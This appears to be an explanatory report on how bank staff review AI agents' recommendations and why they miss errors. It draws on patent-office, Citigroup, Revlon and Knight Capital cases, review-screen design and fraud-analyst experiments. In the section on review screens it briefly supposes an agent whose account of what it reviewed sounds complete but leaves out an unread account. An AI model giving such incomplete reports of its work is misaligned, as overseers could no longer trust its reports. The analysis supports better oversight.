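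But reviewers may get feedback on only one kind of mistake. An investigator who receives a needless escalation can complain about it, but a reviewer who wrongly dismisses an alert may never find out. Kunar and colleagues found that feedback exaggerating people's misses made them too ready to report cancers in a simulated mammography task. If reviewers mostly hear complaints about needless escalations, they could plausibly become too reluctant to escalate, although the experiment did not test that.

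An AI agent's errors at a bank may be rarer than the targets in many of the experiments. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets on 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%. If an agent is wrong once in 1,000 alerts, the size of the effect has to be extrapolated from these higher rates.

The effect probably extends beyond student volunteers. Radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it, and drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Radiologists resemble document reviewers in that their images stay in view until they choose to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes. Network security may be an even closer match for alert review, because analysts must investigate alerts one by one and most are false positives, according to *Mapping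 between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

### Less time per case

The best evidence about review time comes from professionals who review documents at the US Patent Office. Examiners get a set number of hours for each application, and each promotion cuts that number by 10% to 15%. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and from 19.7 hours to 10.2 in compound tools, one of the simplest.

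Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what happens when the same person has less time. They followed individual examiners through 1.4 million applications. The office assigns applications within a technology group roughly at random, so senior examiners were not getting better applications. As examination time fell by about half, grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, after the researchers accounted for years of experience.

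Patent examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also became less likely to reject an application as obvious, a judgement that takes especially long because it often requires piecing together several earlier documents. Comparing the garden centre's deposits across two years is similar work on a smaller scale. If banks follow the same pattern, staff with less time for each review will first miss the errors they can find only by comparing two records.

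By law, a patent examiner who cannot give grounds for rejection must grant the patent, so running out of time favours the applicant. Time pressure similarly favours approving an agent's draft if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason.

The study does not identify which patents were invalid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time would on average decide correctly, and they support this with evidence that the additional patents were weaker, as owners tended to renew them less often and later patents tended to cite them less. Promotion to the highest grades also lets examiners approve applications without a second signature, which could raise grant rates, but promotions at lower grades cut review time without removing that requirement. The main limit for a bank is that the size of the effect may not carry over, because patent examiners lose hours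 of review time while bank reviewers lose minutes.

### A thousand clearances a day

Suppose a bank's AI agents recommend clearing 1,000 alerts a day, and 10 of those clearances are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, two wrong clearances get through each day, or 500 over 250 working days. If they catch 40%, six get through each day, or 1,500 over the same period.

Reviewers might not notice that they are catching fewer errors. If ten reviewers share the queue, each sees 100 clearances a day, of which one is wrong on average. If their detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, each catches about two errors in a five-day week instead of four, a difference that could easily be luck. Their manager would see the team's reported errors fall from eight a day to four, and might think the agent had improved.

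The lower catch rate also makes the day easier. With a *d′* of 2, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors needlessly reject about 122 correct clearances a day, compared with about 12 for reviewers who catch 40%. Each needless rejection creates extra work, so a team that gradually becomes more lenient will feel more efficient.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes that real review is possible only if the total time needed to check the outputs does not exceed the time reviewers have. If the ten reviewers each have seven hours a day, they have 4,200 minutes between them, or 4.2 minutes for each of 1,000 clearances. If a proper check takes eight minutes, they need 8,000 minutes, the work of about 19 people. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit more work. A bank has more control over its queue,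 but it can't cut alerts just to suit its staffing.

Agents make the shortage of time worse because they can write faster than people can read. If each clearance comes with a 700-word rationale and a reviewer reads 250 words a minute, reading takes 2.8 minutes and leaves 1.4 minutes to open any records. If the agents' output rises to 1,500 clearances a day and the team stays the same size, each reviewer has 2.8 minutes per clearance, which is enough to read the rationale but not to check any of it. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives a more extreme example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who needs 11 hours to verify them. He says there is commercial pressure not to count those hours.

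A throughput target can make all of these problems worse. A reviewer who is behind on her target will probably skip the break that would have restored her attention. She also goes through cases faster, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when items arrive faster, even if the share of signals stays the same.

The target also changes how each mistake affects her. If she rejects a draft, she may have to spend 20 minutes on the case and miss the day's target, while a wrong approval has no consequences that she will notice. A bank that regards a missed case as 99 times worse than a needless rejection may therefore be rewarding its staff for treating the two as equally bad. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that people with an incentive to rush will probably defer to the AI.

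Having less time to check each draft is especially harmful when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong, and a reviewer treats a miss as ten times worse than a needless rejection. If her *d′*, which measures how well she can tell wrong drafts from correct ones, is 2, she catches about 44% of the errors. If hurrying cuts her *d′* to 1, the best threshold for rejecting a draft is so high that she catches only about 4%. Wrong and correct drafts now look so alike to her that she can't catch many more errors without rejecting a great many correct clearances.

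With ten reviewers spending eight minutes on each clearance, the bank in this example can properly examine 525 of its 1,000 clearances a day. If it chose those 525 at random, left the rest unreviewed and caught 80% of the errors in those it checked, it would catch 42% of all errors. That is slightly more than the hurried team catches by approving or rejecting all 1,000, and the bank would know which clearances nobody had checked.

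## How does the review screen lead staff to misread or approve a wrong result?

A review screen can mislead staff about what they are approving, so that even a careful reviewer can draw the wrong conclusion. It can also make approving so much easier than checking that few people check, and reviewers then miss errors they would have found by opening one more record. Both problems contributed to two expensive mistakes at Citigroup, and courts and regulators have described in detail what the staff saw.

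### A label that three people misread

In 2020 Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11 it intended to send the lenders only interest. According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a judgment by the Second Circuit federal appeals court, the easiest and perhaps only way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Flexcube would then send out the principal, about $894 million, by default, so staff had to direct it to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank.

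Citibank's six-eye check required three people to approve the payment. An employee of a contractor in India entered it, his team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. To keep the principal in the bank, the employee had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. All three people believed PRINCIPAL was enough. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a screenshot in which the user has clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account. Anyone who checked that field would have thought the principal was staying in the bank.

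Flexcube warned that funds would leave the bank but did not give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning would also have been true of the correct payment.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A trial judge ruled that they could keep it. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. The courts were deciding who should keep the money, so their judgments are good evidence of what happened but don't establish that the Flexcube screen, rather than poor training, was to blame.

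The case shows a weakness in maker-checker control. If two checkers each independently catch nine in ten errors, only one error in 100 gets past both. But if they misread a label the same way the maker did, every error that depends on that misreading gets through, however many people sign. These approvals count as rubber-stamping, even if nobody was careless, because reading the PRINCIPAL field could not have revealed the error.

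An AI agent's review screen could have the same fault. Suppose the garden centre's alert has a field that reads "Prior-year activity: verified". This could mean that the agent retrieved last April's records, compared the monthly totals, or compared the individual deposits. Only comparing the individual deposits would reveal that three large ones had become six small ones. A reviewer who assumes the agent did this has no reason to open the records.

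Such misunderstandings would be easier to catch if the screen showed the result of an action as well as its settings. If Flexcube had shown "Amount leaving the bank: about $900 million", nobody would have needed to know what FRONT and FUND meant.

### A list of 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order system let traders enter either the basket's dollar value in the "Notional" field or the number of index units in the "Quantity" field. The trader typed 58 million into the Quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the resulting basket was worth about $444 billion.

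Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. Their *Final Notices* (2024) both describe what the trader saw at each stage.

| Stage | What the trader saw | What the trader did |
|---|---|---|
| Value check | −58,000,000 in the "Value at Benchmark" field | Clicked "Execute" |
| Warning pop-up, 08:56 | The first 18 of 711 warnings | Clicked "Override soft warnings" |
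| Final confirmation | 291 orders worth about $196 billion in total | Clicked "OK" |
| Risk system, 09:07 | An $800 million short position, growing fast, where the trader expected a long position of $1.075 billion | Found the error and cancelled the order by 09:10:30 |

The figure at the value check was wrong because a price feed had failed. The software normally multiplied the quantity by the index price, but without the feed it used a price of −1. The trader saw the expected 58 million and moved on. The minus sign may have seemed natural for a sale, though neither regulator says so. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

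The pop-up combined two kinds of warning. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and these stopped $248 billion of the basket. The other 646 were soft warnings, and one click overrode them all. Reading the whole list meant going through about 40 screenfuls. According to the PRA, the warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom, and it didn't state the size. It read: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" was the system's term for the basket's total value.)

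Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and found that the pop-up "was poorly designed". The PRA fined it £33.9 million for failings over four years and said traders could click through the pop-ups "with ease".

### Why people stop reading warnings

Warning fatigue is when people stop reading warnings because they see so many that require no action. The PRA describes an earlier incident that suggests it had affected this trading desk. In November 2020, a trader there closed a pop-up that correctly warned of price limits on the orders, and later said the desk often got the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. That August, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft warnings. The regulators did not measure what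 share of the warnings were false alarms, so fatigue is a plausible but not established explanation of the 2022 error.

Ignoring warnings can become a habit when most of them are false alarms. Suppose one order in 1,000 is wrong, and the system warns about every wrong order and about 30% of the correct ones. Only about one warning in 300 then points to a wrong order, so a trader who overrides them all will nearly always be right. If the system still warns about every wrong order but only about 1% of the correct ones, about one warning in 11 points to a wrong order, and reading the warnings becomes much more worthwhile.

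Putting every warning in one list also hides differences in importance. In May 2018 a client of the same firm wanted it to buy and sell the same large block of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its size limit. Staff saw that the purchase had been rejected and resubmitted part of that order, but they did not see that the sale had also been rejected until the market had closed. The firm bought two million shares without the matching sale and lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system did not link related alerts or rank them by size, so staff handled them in sequence. A bank's review queue would have the same weakness if it listed an out-of-date phone number the same way as an unexplained $2 million transfer.

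Showing fewer alerts can also fail if the system removes the wrong ones. During the 2022 error, a Citigroup team was monitoring for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. A second desk, covering for absent colleagues, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. It was busy answering clients' questions about the fall in the market and searching the news for a cause.

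The final confirmation is the hardest part of the case to blame on the display. It correctly showed a total of $196 billion, about 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader still clicked "OK". The trader had by then checked another value that looked right, and may have treated the last box as a formality and not read it, in which case a clearer screen would not have helped.

The FCA regarded the lack of a hard block, not the pop-up, as the central failure. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022, that traders could not override. The London desk had no such limit. A limit like New York's would have stopped the order whether or not the trader read the pop-up, and the firm added one in London 11 days later.

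### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Warnings can also fail because they go where nobody looks for them. Knight Capital was a US stockbroker, not a bank. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that in July 2012 a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new code. Before the market opened on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the missed server.

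When the market opened, that server began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had not designed these 97 emails as alerts, and staff "generally did not review them when they were received". The SEC said only that the emails gave Knight a potential opportunity to find the fault before the market opened, so describing them as 97 unread warnings, as people sometimes do, overstates what it found. Staff who read one would still have had to connect the name of a function retired nine years earlier with the code installed that week.

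The screen that senior staff did watch showed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but it did not show the limit. Staff could only tell that the firm had passed it if they already knew what it was. A figure such as "cash deposits this month: $51,000" is similarly hard to interpret if the reviewer can't see what is normal for that customer.

None of these cases involved an AI agent. Revlon is the closest match to an employee approving an agent's draft, because nobody at Knight or at Citigroup in 2022 was reviewing a prepared recommendation. The cases show that experienced staff can misread a field or click past a warning with very large sums at stake, and that other approvers may share the same misunderstanding. They can't show how often this happens, because courts and regulators investigate disasters, not the many days when staff use the same screens correctly.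 Several controls failed together in each case, so we also can't say how much of the loss a better screen would have prevented.

### A recommendation or a prompt to look closer

A screen that opens with "Dismiss: seasonal trade" gives the reviewer an explanation before she has seen any deposits. Each deposit can then seem to confirm it, because a garden centre should take in cash in spring. Psychologists call the influence of an initial figure or judgement "anchoring". If she sees the six deposits first, she has to think of an explanation herself and may suspect that the owner is splitting the cash.

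The experiments with students and radiologists described earlier show that people follow wrong recommendations, but they did not test whether seeing the recommendation later would help. A chess experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues comes closer, because it compared recommendations with alerts that left the decision to the player. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI system showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told them that the moment was critical. In the rest, they played without help.

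Recommendations and alerts both improved play compared with no help. A recommendation improved the move itself more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, when they had no advice. With only an alert, players slowed down and improved less on that move, but played better on the moves that followed. Strong players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from an alert alone, while weaker players got less and often needed more explicit help.

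Poulidis and colleagues think the recommendations interrupted the players' own thinking and left them less prepared for what came next. Another possible reason is that the best move for a computer can lead to a position that a person doesn't know how to play. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a separate chess study, argues that recommending an expert system's move assumes the player will then continue as well as the system would. It proposes instead recommending the move that gives the particular player the best prospects. If that explains the decline, choosing recommendations that people can follow up would avoid it without withholding recommendations.

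The chess results only partly apply to banks. The AI's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment did not test how players respond to bad recommendations, which is the main concern when bank staff review an agent's work. Moves in a game also depend on one another, while most alerts are separate cases. The closest parallel is within a single case. If an agent gives the reviewer a finished conclusion about the garden centre's first account, she may be less prepared to investigate the second account on her own.

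An alert also helps only if the system can identify what needs attention, as the chess program could with critical moments. An agent that has missed the change in the garden centre's deposits can't direct the reviewer to them. Staff who rely on alerts may overlook whatever the agent has overlooked, just as Skitka's students often missed events that their aid did not flag. A bank could avoid some of these errors by using fixed rules for the prompts. For instance, whenever a draft relies on a monthly total, the screen could display a prompt to compare the number and size of the deposits.

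### Clicks, defaults and bulk approval

The screen's design also determines how much effort each choice takes. If only rejection requires a written reason, a busy reviewer may approve a draft she has doubts about. The Citigroup pop-up offered "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", so a trader who doubted one order had to cancel the whole basket to stop it. Requiring a reason for both choices would make the effort more equal, though reviewers may soon start pasting the same sentence every time.

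The time it takes to find the source documents affects whether a reviewer can check the agent's work. In the last section's example, each reviewer had 4.2 minutes per clearance and spent 2.8 of them reading the agent's rationale. If finding last year's deposits in another system takes three minutes and comparing them takes one, the review takes 6.8 minutes, and the reviewer doesn't have time for the check. If a link opens the right records in ten seconds, the review takes just under four minutes, which is within the time available.

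A link to the evidence saves time for reviewers who intend to check it, but it may not persuade others to check. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though a gauge on the same screen showed the correct reading.

Bulk approval lets a reviewer approve many cases with one action. If each draft in a batch of 50 independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who approves whole batches because each draft is 99% safe would approve at least one error in about 39% of batches (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The errors may also be related, because the agent groups cases it has classified as similar. If it wrongly treats split deposits as seasonal trade, one click could approve the same mistake in several cases.

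However, seeing similar cases together can help. If a table listed 50 shops with the number of cash deposits in this April and last April, a shop whose deposits rose from three to six might stand out more than it would in its own file. This works only if the table includes the column that reveals the error, because a list of 50 customer names, each marked "seasonal", would give the reviewer nothing to compare.

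### What does "92% confident" mean?

Some agents attach a confidence score to their recommendations. If the garden centre's draft shows "92%", a reviewer may assume that 92 out of 100 such drafts are right. The number might instead be the language model's rating of its own answer, the alert's similarity to alerts the bank has dismissed before, or the share of the required records that the agent found. An agent could find all the required records and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

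A score is calibrated if it matches how often drafts with that score are right. To test this, a bank could fully recheck 1,000 drafts with scores of about 95%. If only 900 were right, the error rate would be 10%, twice the 5% the score implied. Reviewers who took the score literally would be checking too little.

Even a calibrated confidence score may be useless for deciding which drafts to check. If 92% of a bank's alerts are harmless, an agent could recommend dismissing every alert with 92% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, but a laundering case would get the same score as an innocent shop. Scores help staff choose what to check only if they are lower on the drafts that are wrong. A bank has to test for this separately from calibration, and both tests require a sample of cases whose true outcomes are known.

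### One alert on two screens

The two invented screens below both show the garden centre's alert with the agent's mistaken recommendation to dismiss it. The owner has a second account, which the agent has not read.

| Field | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the screen | "DISMISS" in large green letters | "Six cash deposits of $8,000 to $9,500 in April, all below the $10,000 reporting limit" |
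| Comparison with last year | "Prior-year activity: verified" | "This April: 6 deposits, $51,000 in total. Last April: 3 deposits, $51,000 in total, each above $10,000" |
| Accounts | "Customer reviewed" | "Account 1: read by the agent. Account 2: not read" |
| Warnings | Fourteen lines in the same yellow, with only the first five visible | "Same total, but more and smaller deposits." Routine notes, such as an old phone number, are on a separate page |
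| Source documents | A tab with 23 files | Each figure links to the bank record behind it |
| Confidence | "92%" | "Staff fully rechecked 400 similar dismissals last quarter, and 12 were wrong" |
| Agent's recommendation | A 700-word rationale below the green heading | Two sentences below the evidence: "Dismiss. The total matches last April's." |
| Buttons | A large "Approve" button, a small "Reject" link that opens a form, and "Approve all 40 similar alerts" | "Dismiss", "Escalate" and "Investigate further" in the same size, each with a short reason |

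Nothing on the poor screen is strictly false. The agent did verify last year's activity, in the sense that it compared the totals, and it did review the customer's main account. A reviewer could read every field and have no reason to doubt the recommendation. On the better screen, she can see that the comparison with last year contradicts the agent's explanation, without opening another system. Making her record a decision before she sees the recommendation would be a stronger measure.

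The bank's own software should fill in the number and size of the deposits whenever this kind of alert appears, because if the agent writes the comparison, it might again give only the totals. The software should also list the accounts the agent didn't read, by comparing the customer's accounts with the log of what the agent opened. If the bank asks the agent what it reviewed, the answer may sound complete but leave out the second account.

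The better version is easy to design for an error that is already known. For other errors, staff have to decide in advance which comparisons each type of alert needs, and they will miss some. If they add a field after every mistake, the screen will eventually be as crowded as Citigroup's pop-up. A bank would have to test both versions with wrong drafts to find out whether reviewers catch more errors with the better one. For the most serious gaps, it could also block anyone from dismissing this alert until someone has opened the second account.

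## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

In experiments, explanations have not reliably helped fraud analysts catch more errors, though they have often made the analysts more confident. Explanations seem to help when they make an answer quicker to check, for example by pointing to the passage that proves or disproves it. If an explanation only gives reasons for the answer, a reviewer may accept a wrong one.

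### What each kind of explanation lets a reviewer check

Some explanations list the factors that most affected a model's score. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) describes a bank that gives its anti-money laundering investigators such a list with each flagged transaction. The bank uses SHAP, a method that assigns each factor a share of the score.

Suppose a model gives a customer a risk score of 10 when it has no information about them. The score is 50 with only the garden centre's six deposits below the reporting limit, 20 with only the owner's new second account, and 80 with both. The deposits add 40 points if they are included first (50 − 10) and 60 if they are included second (80 − 20), so SHAP assigns them the average, 50. The second account adds 10 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so it gets 20. The two contributions add up to the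 full rise from 10 to 80.

A reviewer can check that there were six deposits, but she can't determine from the 50 points whether the owner is splitting cash, because the points only describe the model's calculation. A model that gave far too much weight to new accounts would produce an equally tidy list.

A written rationale argues for the recommendation in sentences, and a link opens a record behind a statement. Each lets her check something different.

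| Explanation | Garden centre example | What she can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor list | "Six deposits below the limit: +50. New second account: +20" | Whether these facts are right | Whether the model weighs them sensibly |
| Written rationale | "Cash rises every spring, and the total matches last April's" | Each statement, and whether the conclusion follows | Facts the rationale leaves out |
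| Link to evidence | Last April's deposit records | Whether the statement agrees with the record | Records that have no link |

Some systems combine SHAP with a language model. In the money-mule system from the first section, described in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the scoring model uses 280 facts about each customer. SHAP identifies the ten that contribute most to the score, and a language model turns those ten into a narrative. Its instructions forbid it to use any other factor or to speculate beyond the case data. This should reduce invented reasons, but it also keeps the other 270 facts out of the narrative, along with anything the scoring model did not use.

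### Three fraud analysts and a risk score

Two experiments run with Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, tested factor lists on professional reviewers. In both, the same three fraud analysts judged real card orders from a large online retailer. The retailer's system automatically approved low-risk orders and declined high-risk ones, so the analysts mostly reviewed uncertain cases.

In the first experiment, described in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues showed the analysts only the order data, then added the model's risk score, and finally a list of the six factors that most influenced it. They compared three ways of choosing the factors: SHAP, LIME (which varies a case's details thousands of times to see which ones change the score) and TreeInterpreter (which works on models built from decision trees).

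| Information shown | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

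With the score, the analysts were 25% faster but 11 percentage points less accurate than with the data alone. Their accuracy with the score was 51%, about what a coin toss would give, since half the orders in the sample were fraudulent. When they also had explanations, their accuracy was 6 to 9 points higher, but still lower than with the data alone.

The saving in time is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The fall in accuracy has a p-value of 0.08, which meets the 10% threshold the researchers used but not the more common 5%. The recovery with explanations and the drop in frauds caught were not significant. The pattern in which a score lowers accuracy and an explanation restores part of it may therefore be due to chance.

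The results also depend on the mix of orders. The researchers made half of them fraudulent, but the real rate among reviewed orders was about 15%. If the analysts caught frauds and declined good orders at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy on the real mix would be 77% with data alone, 72% with the score but no explanation, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Data alone would no longer give the highest accuracy, but the score without an explanation would still give the lowest. This recalculation is rough, because analysts who rarely see fraud may well judge each order differently.

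The three methods also gave different reasons for the same score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their factors, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. One factor appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations. An analyst who read six reasons for a score might have read mostly different ones if the retailer had chosen another method.

### Dollar costs and placebo explanations

The second experiment, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024), was closer to the analysts' real work. It kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 orders in each condition and let the analysts escalate an order to a senior colleague.

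They also added two kinds of placebo explanation. Random ones listed factors picked by chance, and irrelevant ones listed true but useless facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4. If real explanations worked no better than these, the content of the real explanations was probably not helping.

The main measure was "dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. A blocked good order costs 0.8 times its value: there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. An approved fraud costs three times its value. With *B* for the value of good orders blocked, *F* for frauds approved and *L* for all good orders,

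dollar regret = (0.8*B* + 3*F*) / 4*L*

The 4 in the denominator counts each good order once for the sale and three times for the customer's future purchases.

Measuring cost instead of accuracy changes which reviewer looks best. Someone who approved every order unread would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if all orders had the same value, her dollar regret would be about 13%, higher than the analysts' range of about 9% to 12%.

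| Information shown | Dollar regret | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Escalated | Time per order | Time without escalation charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
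| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| Random factors | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| Irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

This time the score improved accuracy, from 76.6% to 82.2% (p = 0.03), because the analysts declined fewer good orders. They did not catch more fraud, and dollar regret did not change significantly. Time per order fell significantly, from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds, as did escalations, from 5.9% to 2.2%.

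Of the 28 seconds saved per order, about 22 came from escalating fewer orders for a second opinion and only about 6 from faster reviews. The researchers added 600 seconds for every escalated order, which averages 35 seconds per order with data alone and 13 with the score. The last column of the table subtracts this added time. A bank whose handling time fell by a third after it introduced a score could easily conclude that its analysts were working faster, when they were mostly escalating fewer cases.

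Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change dollar regret, frauds caught or escalations. Reviews took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. Yet analysts felt more confident in their decisions with some of the explanations. According to a longer version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), they said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The rise to 27% with SHAP was not significant.

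Reviewers caught 38% to 41% of frauds with explanations, compared with 49% with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference is seven to nine cases. For SHAP explanations, a rough 95% interval runs from 27 percentage points fewer frauds caught than with the score alone to 5 points more. The experiment showed no benefit from explanations, and substantial harm remains possible.

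Some of the drop may also have occurred because the analysts became more willing to approve orders. With LIME, they declined fewer good orders as well as fewer frauds. Their *d′*, which measures how well a reviewer tells wrong cases from correct ones, works out at about 1.1, against 1.2 with the score alone, so they may not have become much worse at spotting fraud.

The placebos led to about the same dollar regret as the real explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the other results as similar too, but the share of frauds caught fell from 49% to 30% with irrelevant factors. A rough calculation suggests this drop is unlikely to be chance (p of about 0.02), although with so many comparisons, one such gap could still be luck. The analysts noticed that the placebos were poor and rated the information much lower, but they didn't escalate more often.

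The experiment had only three analysts, and they saw data alone first, SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. They may have gradually learned to ignore explanations, which would make SHAP look slow, or they may have grown tired. They worked for an online merchant, took about a minute per order and got no feedback on their decisions. Explanations could help more with an alert that takes a bank analyst eight minutes. The model was also unsure about the orders, so neither experiment tested what analysts do when a system is confident and wrong.

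### Larger studies of factor lists

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, also involving Feedzai, that avoided some of these problems. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including credit applications and real financial transactions. Each person saw some cases without an explanation and others with one of eight versions of SHAP-style factor lists, in random order.

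None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, not even the one participants found clearest. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. People were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was further from the truth, though this may partly be because some cases mislead both people and models.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes an earlier test that was closer to banking; van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank. Participants judged whether a model's alerts were correct. SHAP explanations affected their reasoning but did not significantly change how well they processed alerts. The model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence for them.

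Staff who feel confident or find an explanation clear aren't necessarily more accurate, so a bank can't evaluate explanations by asking staff whether they like them. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) proposes showing analysts similar past alerts instead of lists of factors. Fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank found this useful and easy to use. But the researchers used only simulated users to test whether it improved decisions, so the analysts' approval doesn't show that they would catch more fraud.

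### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, which the experiments with fraud analysts did not do. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw a recommendation with a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation.

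For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the recommendation. For the logic questions, the researchers prepared a short argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants saw a well-written argument for it, as a bank reviewer does when an agent drafts a mistaken dismissal.

Explaining the AI's recommended answer did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with only the confidence score and 88% when they also saw an explanation. People were more accurate with an explanation when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions, they were less accurate with one when the AI was wrong.

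The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explanations improved accuracy by 5% compared with the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes in this task and so learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which reviewers of bank alerts usually don't.

Showing evidence for both answers made people less likely to accept recommendations the AI was unsure about. When only the praise at the start of a review is highlighted, a reader may stop before reaching the complaint at the end. But two-sided explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either. Participants who doubted a recommendation still had to find the right answer.

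### Does the cost of checking explain the mixed results?

These results may arise because explanations help only when they make checking easier, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes. On this account, people weigh the benefit of thinking about a task against the effort it takes. If they decide it is worthwhile, they can either do the task themselves or verify the AI's answer, perhaps using its explanation. An explanation that leaves checking as hard as before will not reduce over-reliance, and earlier experiments had concentrated on explanations of that sort.

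This account fits the Feedzai results. Analysts still had to compare the listed factors with the order data, and reviews took longer. Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the analysts afterwards. One double-checked the explanations, while another stopped using those that didn't make sense and found this faster. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against other parts of the data.

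*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that, in an experiment on matching documents, highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident but led to worse decisions. The researchers then highlighted passages that were similar in the two documents, whether or not the model had relied on them. This worked better than either the model explanations or no explanation. In one example, the explanation method SHAP failed to highlight a statement about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others. The similarity method highlighted it, so a participant could check the match without reading everything.

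The better screen in the last section worked the same way, by putting the garden centre's deposits from both Aprils side by side.

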